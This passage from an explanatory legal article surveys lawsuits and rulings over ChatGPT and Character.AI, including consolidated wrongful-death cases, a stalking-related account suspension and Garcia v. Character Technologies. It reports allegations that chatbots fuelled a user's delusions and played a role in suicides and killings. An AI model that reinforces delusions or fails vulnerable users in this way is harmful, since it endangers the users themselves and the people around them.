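The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a judge combined it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI, including those over the deaths of Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking. OpenAI supported this and Adam's parents opposed it, according to the order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The judge also paused all 12 cases until a single judge could take them over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. No judge seems to have ruled since then on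 whether OpenAI had a duty to intervene. Tech Justice Law announced three more cases in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Rulings in similar cases

Courts have let some related cases go ahead without deciding whether a chatbot company must intervene. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after allegedly using ChatGPT. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the only question was whether the case overlapped too much with those in the state courts.

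Another ruling that month did require OpenAI to act. A woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But this was a temporary order to protect an identifiable person from someone else, so it is closer to *Tarasoff* than to a suicide case.

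OpenAI disputes that it has a duty to warn even when other people are in danger. It made that argument in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and also said that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if the court accepts that OpenAI could not have known, the argument may be of little use in *Raine*, where the parents say that the company's own software had recorded the danger.

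The ruling that bears most directly on suicide came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, who used Character.AI. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and found that the company could owe users a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. This duty, which rested on Florida law, was to make the product reasonably safe, not to rescue a particular user. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the case or an appeal court had reviewed the judge's reasoning.
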